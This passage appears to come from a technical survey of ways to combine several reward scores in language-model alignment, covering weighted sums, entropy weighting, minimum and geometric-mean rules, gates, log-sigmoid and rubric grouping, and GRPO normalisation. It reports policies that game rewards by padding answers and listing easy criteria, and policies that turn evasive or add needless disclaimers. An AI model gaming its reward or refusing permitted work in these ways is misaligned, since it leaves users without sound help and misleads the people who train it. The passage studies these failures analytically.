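A gating network makes the weights harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the inside of reward models, doesn't reduce ArmoRM's gating network to a single set of weights, because any fixed summary would be misleading. The names of the heads may also be unreliable. The LessWrong forum post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* reports an audit in which only one of ArmoRM's 19 heads predicted human choices better than chance on Anthropic's comparisons, while 17 or 18 did so on RewardBench and HelpSteer2. This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because a head can measure its own value correctly without predicting overall choices, particularly in a dataset where helpfulness and harmlessness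 often conflict. But a large weight on a head named "safety" is weak evidence that a combined score rewards safety on a new kind of text.

### ENCORE and weights based on rating entropy

ENCORE sets weights by reliability, and needs neither preference labels nor further training to do so. Li and colleagues chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination or protecting privacy, from a pool of 100. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on each rule. The researchers then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

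H = −Σ p(rating) · log p(rating)

where p(rating) is the share of responses that received a given rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's comparisons, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, and −0.93 on both together. The researchers suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing, while a judge that can apply a rule confidently concentrates its ratings on a few values. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

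w_k = exp( −H_k / τ ) / Σ exp( −H_j / τ )

with τ = 2. A very large τ would make the weights equal, and a very small one would give nearly all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy.

The default setting keeps the weights fairly close together. On a scale with ten possible ratings, entropy can't exceed ln 10 = 2.3, so no rule can have more than exp(2.3 / 2) = 3.2 times the weight of another. Two rules with entropies of 1.0 and 1.6 would get weights in the ratio 1.35 to 1.

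To justify the formula, the researchers consider what would happen if a designer fitted the weights to preferences instead. For one pair, let z be +1 if people preferred response A and −1 if they preferred B. Let d_k be rule k's rating of A minus its rating of B, and let G be the weighted sum of these differences. The Bradley-Terry loss is log(1 + exp(−zG)), and its derivative with respect to w_k is

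−z · d_k · sigmoid( −zG )

If a rule's ratings are unrelated to people's choices, z · d_k is positive about as often as it is negative. Over many pairs the terms nearly cancel, so a weight that starts close to zero stays there. Fitting would therefore give an uninformative rule little weight, and ENCORE aims to get a similar result from the ratings alone.

The proof covers uninformative rules, but a rule with high entropy can be informative. Suppose a rule rates preferred responses evenly from 6 to 10 and rejected ones evenly from 1 to 5. All ten ratings are equally common, so its entropy is as high as possible, yet it ranks every pair correctly. Conversely, a rule that rates almost everything 10 has low entropy even if its few lower ratings are mistakes. The theorem assumes that a rule with maximum entropy doesn't rate better responses higher, so the measured correlations are the only evidence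 linking entropy to accuracy. They come from ten rules on two datasets, although the researchers report the same pattern with a smaller rating model and other sample sizes.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with ten heads and compared ways of weighting them on RewardBench's safety tasks. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Weights | Do Not Answer, refusal is right | XSTest, answering is right | All five safety tasks |
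|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

All four methods scored at least 97% on the other three tasks. Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from Do Not Answer, where the gain is 17 pairs out of only 136 in RewardBench. Averaging just the five lowest-entropy rules also beat a random selection of rules, but did worse than weighting all ten.

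In a second experiment with a different starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%. Random weights scored 80.6% and a single randomly chosen rule scored 78.1%, so equal weights were an unusually weak comparison in this experiment. ENCORE's reported average also doesn't match its results on the individual tasks, which imply an average of about 87%. The evidence favours ENCORE over equal weights for these safety rules, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

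It is less clear that the method would work for combining helpfulness with harmlessness. All ten safety rules contribute to one goal, so giving more weight to the reliable ones is much like improving an ensemble. When values conflict, the same formula would weight them by how concentrated each scorer's ratings were, which has nothing to do with how much each value matters. Separate reward models also produce continuous scores, whose entropy depends on how the designer divides them into bins. With fixed bins, doubling a model's scores adds about 0.69 to its entropy and lowers its weight relative to the others by about 30%. The published tests also measure only the ranking of pairs, so it is not known how a policy trained on the combined score would behave.

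### Good compromises that no weights select

A response is Pareto-optimal if no other available response is at least as good on every value and better on one. The cautious answer, E, is Pareto-optimal. B and A are more helpful but less harmless, and C is more harmless but less helpful. But no non-negative weights put E first, because it beats B only when w is below 0.22 and beats C only when w is above 0.44.

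The reason is easiest to see on a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. Responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The winner is the last response the line touches as it slides up and to the right. That response must lie on the outer edge of the points, where a rubber band stretched around them would lie. At E's helpfulness of −0.6, the edge between C and B has a harmlessness of 1.25. E's harmlessness is only 0.9, so E lies inside the band, and a line of any permitted slope touches A, B or C last.

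*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the supporting hyperplane theorem to extend this argument to any number of values. *ParetoHqD* notes that if the best compromises all lie on a curve that bends inwards, only the two extremes can get the highest weighted score. A designer could then try every weight and get only refusals and harmful answers.

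This limit matters most when choosing among a few fixed responses, as in best-of-n. A trained policy can randomise between responses. If it writes B and C half the time each, its average scores are −0.6 for helpfulness and 1.25 for harmlessness, which matches E on one value and beats it on the other. Mixing can achieve any point on the line between two achievable averages, so the best averages can't curve inwards. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because a mixture of two policies has a KL divergence no greater than the average of theirs. Jiang and colleagues show that under these conditions and some technical assumptions, every Pareto-optimal trade-off is the solution for some set of weights.

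Real training may still miss some trade-offs. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that a weighted sum explored the trade-offs irregularly in a language-model alignment task, and attributes this to the non-convex behaviour of large neural networks. The difficulty is in finding the best policy for a given set of weights, so a different aggregation rule wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Averages can also hide what each user receives. A policy that alternates between B and C has better average scores than one that always writes E, but half of its users get a refusal. A designer who wants every response reasonably good on both values needs a non-linear rule, because a weighted sum does not reward consistency.

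## Rules that stop one value from making up for another

A weighted sum sets no limit on compensation, where a high score on one value makes up for a low score on another. With equal weights on the standardised scores, a response with a harmlessness score of −5 ties with the balanced answer (B) if its helpfulness score is 6.3. Many designers would reject such a response however helpful it was, and several aggregation rules let them do so. Under some of these rules, each further drop in a poor score takes a larger gain elsewhere to offset, while under others no gain can offset a poor score.

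### The minimum

The strictest rule takes the lowest score:

combined score = min( z₁, z₂, …, z_K )

Once the perplexity gate has removed the garbled response (D), B ranks first with 0.5, followed by E with −0.6, A with −1.0 and C with −2.0. Taking the minimum also favors consistency. A policy that alternates between B and C averages −0.75, which is worse than the −0.6 of a policy that always writes E. This holds only if the designer takes the minimum for each response and then averages. If the designer averages the scores first and then takes the minimum, the alternating policy ties with E.

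The rule treats equal scores on two values as equally acceptable. A designer who disagrees can subtract a different reference value from each score before taking the minimum, which makes the minimum more flexible than a weighted sum. For example, no weights rank E first, but the minimum does if the reference values are E's own scores, −0.6 and 0.9. E's lowest difference is then 0, while every other response scores below E on at least one value and so has a negative minimum. The same method can rank any Pareto-optimal response first, although responses with identical scores will tie.

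Taking the minimum score is often too strict. It ranks a response with scores of 0.50 and 0.50 above one with 0.49 and 3.0. It is also sensitive to noise, because the lowest of several scores is often the one with the largest downward error. If a response's true score is zero on each of ten values, and each scorer has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, its lowest score will average −1.54. With more scorers, the winner depends more on which response happens to have no large downward error.

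### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the scores is less strict:

product = s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K

geometric mean = ( s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K )^(1/K)

Taking the root returns the product to the original scale without changing the ranking. All the scores must be positive. Otherwise, two standardised scores of −2 would multiply to 4, and a response that is terrible on both values would beat the balanced answer, whose product is 0.4. Quantiles and win probabilities avoid this problem.

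Multiplying the scores still lets one value make up for another, but in proportion, so doubling one score offsets halving another. If no score can exceed 1, a high score often can't rise enough to make up for a very low one. For example, a response that scores 0.1 on one of two values can't beat a response that scores 0.4 on both, because its product is at most 0.1 and the other's is 0.16.

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a geometric mean to train a small Qwen model for conversation. They give each response a score U for the user's welfare and a score L for what they call the model's welfare, and include √(U·L) in the reward. They chose this term because it is zero if either party gets nothing and an improvement counts for more when it goes to the worse-off party. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

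The geometric mean prevents U and L from making up for each other, but each is itself a weighted sum, so a high score on one component can still make up for a low score on another within the same total. Answer quality makes up 50% of U and 40% of L, and the rest depends on length, reasoning time and the form of the model's reasoning. If every component runs from 0 to 1, an answer that scores 0 for quality and 1 on everything else has U = 0.5, L = 0.6 and a combined score of 0.55. Zhu and colleagues report an 11.3% rise in user satisfaction, but their method also changes how the model reasons, so the rise isn't evidence for the geometric mean in particular.

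Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward by multiplying simple text features, adding one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this reward and tracked its score from a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement. When they rewarded length alone, at one point per hundred words, the larger model's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell. Multiplying length by the share of distinct three-word sequences made the fall much smaller. When they also multiplied by relevance to the question, the score kept rising.

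They also report that multiplying the features worked better than adding them. But their length factor has no upper limit, so a 300-word response in which half the three-word sequences are distinct scores the same as a 150-word response in which all of them are. A designer who wants multiplication to stop one value from making up for another should cap every factor.

### A family of rules between the sum and the minimum

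The average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to a family that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

combined score = ( ( s₁^ρ + … + s_K^ρ ) / K )^(1/ρ)

The scores must be positive and ρ can't exceed 1. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the average. It approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches 0 and the minimum as ρ falls towards −∞. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one value replaces another. It is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum.

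A designer can get the same rankings by transforming each score and then adding. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their transformation from the economics of risk:

U(s) = ( s^(1−γ) − 1 ) / ( 1 − γ ), or ln s when γ = 1

The sum of these terms ranks responses in the same order as the formula above with ρ = 1 − γ, and it makes the exchange rate easy to read. One point of harmlessness is worth (helpfulness / harmlessness)^γ points of helpfulness. If helpfulness is 0.8 and harmlessness is 0.2, a point of harmlessness is worth 1 point of helpfulness at γ = 0, 4 at γ = 1 and 16 at γ = 2.

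The table applies four members of the family to the quantiles of the example's scores.

| Response | Average (ρ = 1) | Geometric mean (ρ → 0) | Harmonic mean (ρ = −1) | Minimum (ρ → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| B, balanced | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| C, a refusal | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| E, cautious | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The balanced answer scores almost the same under the average and the geometric mean because its two quantiles are similar. The harmful answer ranks second under the average but falls below the cautious answer under the geometric mean.

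The main practical difficulty is estimating very low quantiles. With 100 base-model samples, nobody can tell a quantile of 0.01 from one of 0.001, but at γ = 1 the difference between them counts as much as the difference between 0.1 and 1. Raising every quantile below 0.01 to 0.01 would prevent this. The family also applies one value of γ everywhere, so it can't forbid trade-offs below a certain harmlessness score while allowing them above it.

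### Thresholds and gates

A threshold expresses that view directly. The designer maximises one score subject to a minimum level on the others:

maximise helpfulness, subject to harmlessness ≥ t

With a standardised harmlessness threshold of 0.8 and D already removed, only the refusal, C, and the cautious answer, E, qualify. The rule selects E because its helpfulness of −0.6 is higher than C's −2.0. A wins at thresholds up to −1.0, B from there to 0.5, E up to 0.9, and C up to 2.0. Above 2.0 no response qualifies, so the designer also needs a fallback.

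The rule's weakness is the sudden change at the threshold. B scores 0.3 below the threshold of 0.8, or 0.6 points on the raw scale. A judge of harmlessness would prefer a response exactly at the threshold to B only about 65% of the time, yet the rule treats B as unusable. The scorer therefore has to be accurate near the threshold, which high average accuracy doesn't guarantee.

Gates generalise the idea, since the condition can concern anything about the prompt or the response. Designers often write a gate as a factor of 1 or 0 that multiplies the rest of the score. This goes wrong if the rest can be negative, because a response that fails the gate and gets 0 then beats one that passes with −0.5. Failing responses need a score lower than any passing response can get.

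Meta used a gate to train its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It had one reward model for safety and one for helpfulness, both with scores between 0 and 1, and switched between them:

- If the prompt carried a tag for requests likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the safety score counted.
- Otherwise the helpfulness score counted.

A high helpfulness score couldn't make up for a very low safety score. But on untagged prompts, a safety score of 0.16 didn't reduce a response's combined score. On tagged prompts, helpfulness didn't affect the combined score, so a refusal could score highest even when a careful answer was possible.

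Kim and Seo instead choose the formula by question type. For open-ended questions, they multiply length, variety and relevance. For questions with a definite answer, they replace length and relevance with similarity to a reference answer, rescaled to match the range of the length score. This version tracked the larger reward model most consistently on both datasets. GPT-4 labelled the questions, and the researchers agreed with 83% of a sample of 100 labels, so roughly one question in six may have been scored with the wrong formula.

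### The log-sigmoid rule

The rules so far start from a formula. Wang and colleagues start from a goal and derive the formula from it. They call a response good on some value if a judge of that value would prefer it to a reference response. They then want the policy to write what the base model writes on the occasions when its response is good. By Bayes' rule, that target is

π_target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(good | x, y)^(1/β)

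With β = 1 this is exactly the base model's distribution given a good response. The target matches the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y | x) · exp( u(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), if the reward is

u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y)

The Bradley-Terry formula gives this probability as sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score, so the reward for one value is log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

For several values, the goal is a response that is good on every one. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

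combined score = Σ log sigmoid( r_i(x, y) − r_ref,i(x) )

Adding the transformed scores acts like a logical "and", because the exponential of their sum is the probability that the text is good on every value.

Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two values, and another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores are 2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60, which both sum to about 4.39. The log-sigmoid rule in effect multiplies the win rates, giving 0.81 and 0.446. With β = 1, the trained policy's odds of writing the first response rather than the second are 1.8 times the base model's.

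The rule also limits the reward for improving a score that is already high. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies a response's odds by about 10 when the policy trains on raw scores, but by only 1.01 under the log-sigmoid rule. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart. An extra point on a value is worth 1 − p, where p is the chance of beating the reference. For the harmful answer (A), with the base model's medians as references, p is 0.88 on helpfulness and 0.12 on harmlessness, so a point of harmlessness is worth 7.4 points of helpfulness.

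#### The independence assumption

Independence here means that, for a fixed prompt and response, knowing that a judge found the response helpful doesn't change the probability that a judge would find it harmless. The two values can still conflict across responses, as they do when refusals are harmless but unhelpful.

The assumption fails when scorers overlap. If a designer adds a politeness scorer to a harmlessness scorer, one insult may lower both probabilities, and the rule charges for it twice. Without independence, two probabilities p₁ and p₂ only limit the joint probability to a range:

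max( 0, p₁ + p₂ − 1 ) ≤ p(good on both) ≤ min( p₁, p₂ )

The upper limit applies when the judgements coincide as much as possible, and the minimum of the win probabilities is then the correct rule. In the example, B ranges from 0.42 to 0.69 and E from 0.21 to 0.35, while neither A nor C can exceed 0.12. With D removed, B therefore ranks first however the judgements depend on each other. In closer contests, the winner can depend on what is assumed about this dependence.

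#### Reference values in place of weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, because a weighted version has no clear interpretation. They adjust the reference values instead. A lower reference makes a value easier to satisfy, so improving it adds less to the combined score, and the policy improves more on the others.

In the example, B stays ahead of A, C and E for any harmlessness reference between about −2.7 and 3.4 on the raw scale, when helpfulness is measured against the base model's median. If the base model's scores follow a bell curve, that range runs from roughly the 5th to the 93rd percentile. The weighted sum was much more sensitive to its weights, since raising the helpfulness weight from 0.50 to 0.57 changed the winner. But if the refusal (C) were the harmlessness reference, C would win, with a probability of 0.060 against 0.033 for B.

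The rule also does less to stop one value from making up for another when every score is far below its reference, because the logarithm of the sigmoid is almost a straight line there. For example, a response four points below the reference on both values is only 1.1 times as likely to be good on both as a response six points below on one value and two points below on the other. The rule works best if the base model can already produce responses near the reference.

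#### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues compared their rule with a weighted sum of raw scores, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For the weighted sum, they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best one. A response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the base model's median on both values. In best-of-n, both references were medians. In reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to an estimated 75th percentile because the weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

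The log-sigmoid rule won more often than the weighted sum in both settings. Wang and colleagues think the logical "and" explains most of the advantage in best-of-n and at low KL divergence, where the policy is too close to the base model for much over-optimisation. At high KL divergence, the weighted sum deteriorated and the gap widened. Each response's two scores were also closer together under the log-sigmoid rule, while the weighted sum more often produced responses that scored high on one value and low on the other.

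However, the definition of a win favours the log-sigmoid rule. A response wins if it scores above a reference on both values, which is almost exactly what the rule optimises when the references are medians. A user who would accept a slightly less harmless answer in return for a much more helpful one might prefer some of the weighted sum's responses.

This objection does not apply to the experiments on single values. In those experiments, policies trained on the transformed score also won more often than policies trained on the raw score at every KL divergence, according to both the larger reward model and a separate language-model judge. They also relied less on two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists to look helpful, and advising users to see a professional to look harmless.

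An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than the raw score, probably because the zero point is arbitrary, so the curve flattens too early on some prompts and too late on others.

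### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues designed a transformation with similar aims. They name it after the Inada conditions, which economists impose on utility functions: more of a good always helps, each extra unit helps less, the benefit of an extra unit falls to zero when there is plenty, and it becomes unlimited when there is none. For a threshold τ and a penalty factor b, the transformed score is

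U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

where U is the utility function with parameter γ given earlier. With the settings they chose, γ = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0, a positive score r becomes ln(r + 1) and a negative score doubles. The part below the threshold is a straight line, so it doesn't meet the condition of unlimited benefit. If two transformed scores are both below their thresholds, one can still make up for the other at a fixed rate.

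The experiment used the language model Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, and trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It transformed only the harmlessness score and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged pairs of responses and, excluding ties, chose the transformed version 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the transformed version was judged better on about 34% of those prompts and worse on about 11%.

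The ablation changed one setting at a time. Win rates leave out ties.

| Settings | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, b = 2 (chosen) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| γ = 1, b = 1 (no extra penalty) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| γ = 0, b = 2 (no diminishing returns) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Without the extra penalty, the policy gave evasive answers, and its helpfulness win rate fell to 7%. Its 88% win rate on harmlessness is misleading because it counts only the 18% of comparisons that weren't ties. Surprisingly, the policy was more evasive with a weaker penalty for harm, and the experiment doesn't establish why.

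The last row weakens the economic argument for the transformation. With no diminishing returns, the transformation is a line that is twice as steep below zero as above it, yet its average win rate is 62.5%, against 63.5% for the chosen settings. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a heavier penalty on negative harmlessness scores. The plain sum was also a weak baseline, because its two weights were equal and untuned, while the transformation's parameters were chosen by a search on validation data. When asked about food and culture, the policy trained on the plain sum repeatedly added disclaimers that it wasn't a doctor, so it was clearly over-optimised.

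The fixed threshold of zero conflicts with the ablation by Wang and colleagues, in which a constant reference made results worse. Zero may have been a reasonable level for this harmlessness model, but a different reward model would need its own reference.

### The five responses under each rule

The table compares the rules on all five responses. The minimum uses standardised scores. The log-sigmoid and Inada columns use raw scores minus the base model's medians, and the Inada column transforms only harmlessness before adding helpfulness.

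| Response | Minimum | Log-sigmoid probability | Inada sum | Helpfulness, if harmlessness is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | −1.0 | 0.105 | −2.00 | Fails |
| B, balanced | 0.5 | 0.504 | 1.49 | Fails |
| C, a refusal | −2.0 | 0.117 | −0.39 | −2.0 |
| D, garbled | 1.25 | 0.854 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| E, cautious | −0.6 | 0.304 | 0.43 | −0.6 |

D, the garbled text, ranks first in every column because both reward models score it highly, so the perplexity gate is still necessary. The log-sigmoid rule gives D an 85% chance of being good on both values.

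After D, the minimum, log-sigmoid and Inada rules all rank B highest. The standardised sum also puts B first, but only narrowly ahead of the harmful answer. Under the log-sigmoid rule, the harmful answer's probability is about a fifth of B's.

### Compensation between written criteria

Compensation can be worse with rubrics, because a rubric may contain dozens of yes-or-no criteria and the easiest ones can outweigh the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in medical advice. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marks as satisfied. If correct triage and a reminder to drink water carry the same weight, the reminder adds as much to the reward and is much easier for a policy to learn.

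The researchers measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so the drop from deleting the key recommendation was no larger than ordinary noise.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on such rewards. They used a language model to judge its coverage, the score on criteria like those used in training, and its appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had written.

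| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as one list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

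Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Two judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

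The remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. Each criterion scores 0 or 1, and the scores within a group are multiplied, so the group's weight counts only if all its criteria are met. Suppose the policy satisfies two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. In a weighted sum with equal weights, a given increase in any of these probabilities raises the expected score by the same amount. In a group, the expected score rises by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per unit of probability gained on the hard criterion, but by only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on each easy one. The groups also have a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that sets the whole group's score to zero.

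The results support grouping criteria over adding their scores, but they don't show that strict conjunction is necessary. Partial credit within groups did about as well, and so did asking the judge for one score on the whole list. The better methods all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding the results. Merging all the criteria into a single group gave similar appropriateness but lower coverage. It also gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of the batches of responses to one prompt, which leaves a policy nothing to learn from.

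None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another, and the policy still writes long answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage, though it lowered the score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. A designer with good sample answers might do better to start with fine-tuning than with any of the rubric rewards.

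### Soft and hard dependence on essential criteria

Some criteria only make sense if others hold. Citing evidence deserves little credit if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such links as a graph with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. If the judge gives criterion i a probability p_i, its adjusted probability is

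q_i = p_i · Π ( q_j + (1 − q_j) · λ_ji )

where the product runs over the conditions j on which it depends. The number λ is the share of credit that survives when the condition fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that applies only when the condition holds. The reward is then a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. If the judge gives "cites evidence" 0.9 and "facts are correct" 0.1, with a strong link, the credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. A plain sum would allow 0.9, and a hard gate would allow nothing.

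They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with each rule. The scores are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft dependence | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependence between criteria. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy judges, since one wrong verdict on a condition removes all the credit that depends on it. The chance of a wrong verdict also grows with the number of conditions. If a response must pass ten essential criteria and the judge is independently right about each 95% of the time, a perfect response passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

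The choice of links in the graph also matters. On the medical benchmark, randomly rewiring the links gave a score 0.9 points below the plain sum's. When a criterion had several conditions, multiplying their support scored 72.6 on the Qwen model, compared with 70.5 for the geometric mean, 69.4 for the average and 68.8 for the maximum. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the soft rule's response to the plain sum's in 73% of the cases that weren't ties.

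Soft dependence still discards some credit that a response deserves. On human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of the legitimate credit for dependent criteria, while hard gates kept 23%. The researchers found that about 92% of the links in the graph were correct, but they did not check how many links were missing.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a hard gate that allows one doubtful score. They train a model that answers questions about images, and label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is the ordinary weighted sum, so additional criteria can raise the reward only if the answer passes the gate.

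Their gate depends on how they first rescale the scores. Rescaling each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1 would give a full pass to the best of several failing responses, so they use a range of 0 to 0.5 when every response to a prompt falls short. The best response then gets exactly 0.5, which counts as a partial pass, and the gate allows one partial pass. A response can therefore still pass the gate by being the least bad of its group on one essential criterion.

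Across three training sets, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than rewarding only a correct final answer. The two methods differed in their criteria and scoring as well as the gate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

### When compensation is the right behaviour

A designer should let scorers that measure the same value compensate for each other, because averaging their scores reduces error. Taking the minimum would use only the lowest score, and a gate would let any one scorer reject the text.

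Some criteria are alternatives. For example, an explanation might need either a formula or a worked example, and a response with one shouldn't lose points for lacking the other. The natural rule is to take the maximum of the two scores, which lets either criterion fully compensate for the other. The graphs that Lv and colleagues use can't represent this relation, because in them a missing condition can only reduce credit.

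Compensation also suits tasks that aim for breadth. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports 62.9 for the weighted sum and 61.1 for groups on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 65.8 against 64.9 on a model twice the size. A survey that covers nine of ten findings is still useful, and a rule that treats the omission as a failure ignores most of what distinguishes a good survey from a poor one. In writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points over the untrained model. Groups still did better on both writing benchmarks, so the gain is evidence only that compensation was harmless there.

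It may be best to let values such as helpfulness and harmlessness make up for each other over only part of their range. Most people would accept a slightly blunter answer if it were much clearer, but not a dangerous dose in return for a friendly tone. One way to do this is to reject answers below a low harmlessness threshold, then rank the rest by a weighted sum. In the example, a standardised threshold of −0.5 removes the harmful answer. With D already gone, the balanced answer wins for any helpfulness weight above 0.35.

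## Training a model on several rewards at once

A rule that ranks responses sensibly can still train a policy badly, because many training algorithms rescale the scores again before using them. One widely used example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used mostly with a single reward, such as answer correctness. Many now apply it to the sum of several rewards.

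### Group-relative training

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, 4 to 16 in most of the experiments below, and each response gets a reward. GRPO then converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

advantage = ( reward − group mean ) / group standard deviation

If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.58, and the advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

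Every token in a response has the same advantage A. For each token, the algorithm maximises

min( s · A, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where s is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response, and clip keeps s between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If A is positive, raising s past 1 + ε brings no further gain, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. PPO, an older algorithm, uses the same clipping but trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

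### Normalising before or after the sum

The simplest way to train on several rewards is to add them and calculate advantages from the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information, using a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the gap and the standard deviation both double. A response that wins on both rewards therefore has no more effect on the policy than a response that wins on one.

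Their remedy, published in January 2026, is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums again across the whole batch, which contains many prompts.

The table shows the advantages for the two responses, leaving out the last step.

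| Case | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response wins on one reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| One response wins on both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Each response wins on a different reward | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The batch step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. Some runs without it failed to converge. The step preserves the difference between the first two rows because it uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch.

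Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that the same loss occurs with continuous scores, for a model that writes image captions. Two of their rewards are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true and useful, and recall is the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covers. Under GRPO, a caption with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 gets the same advantage as one with a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9.

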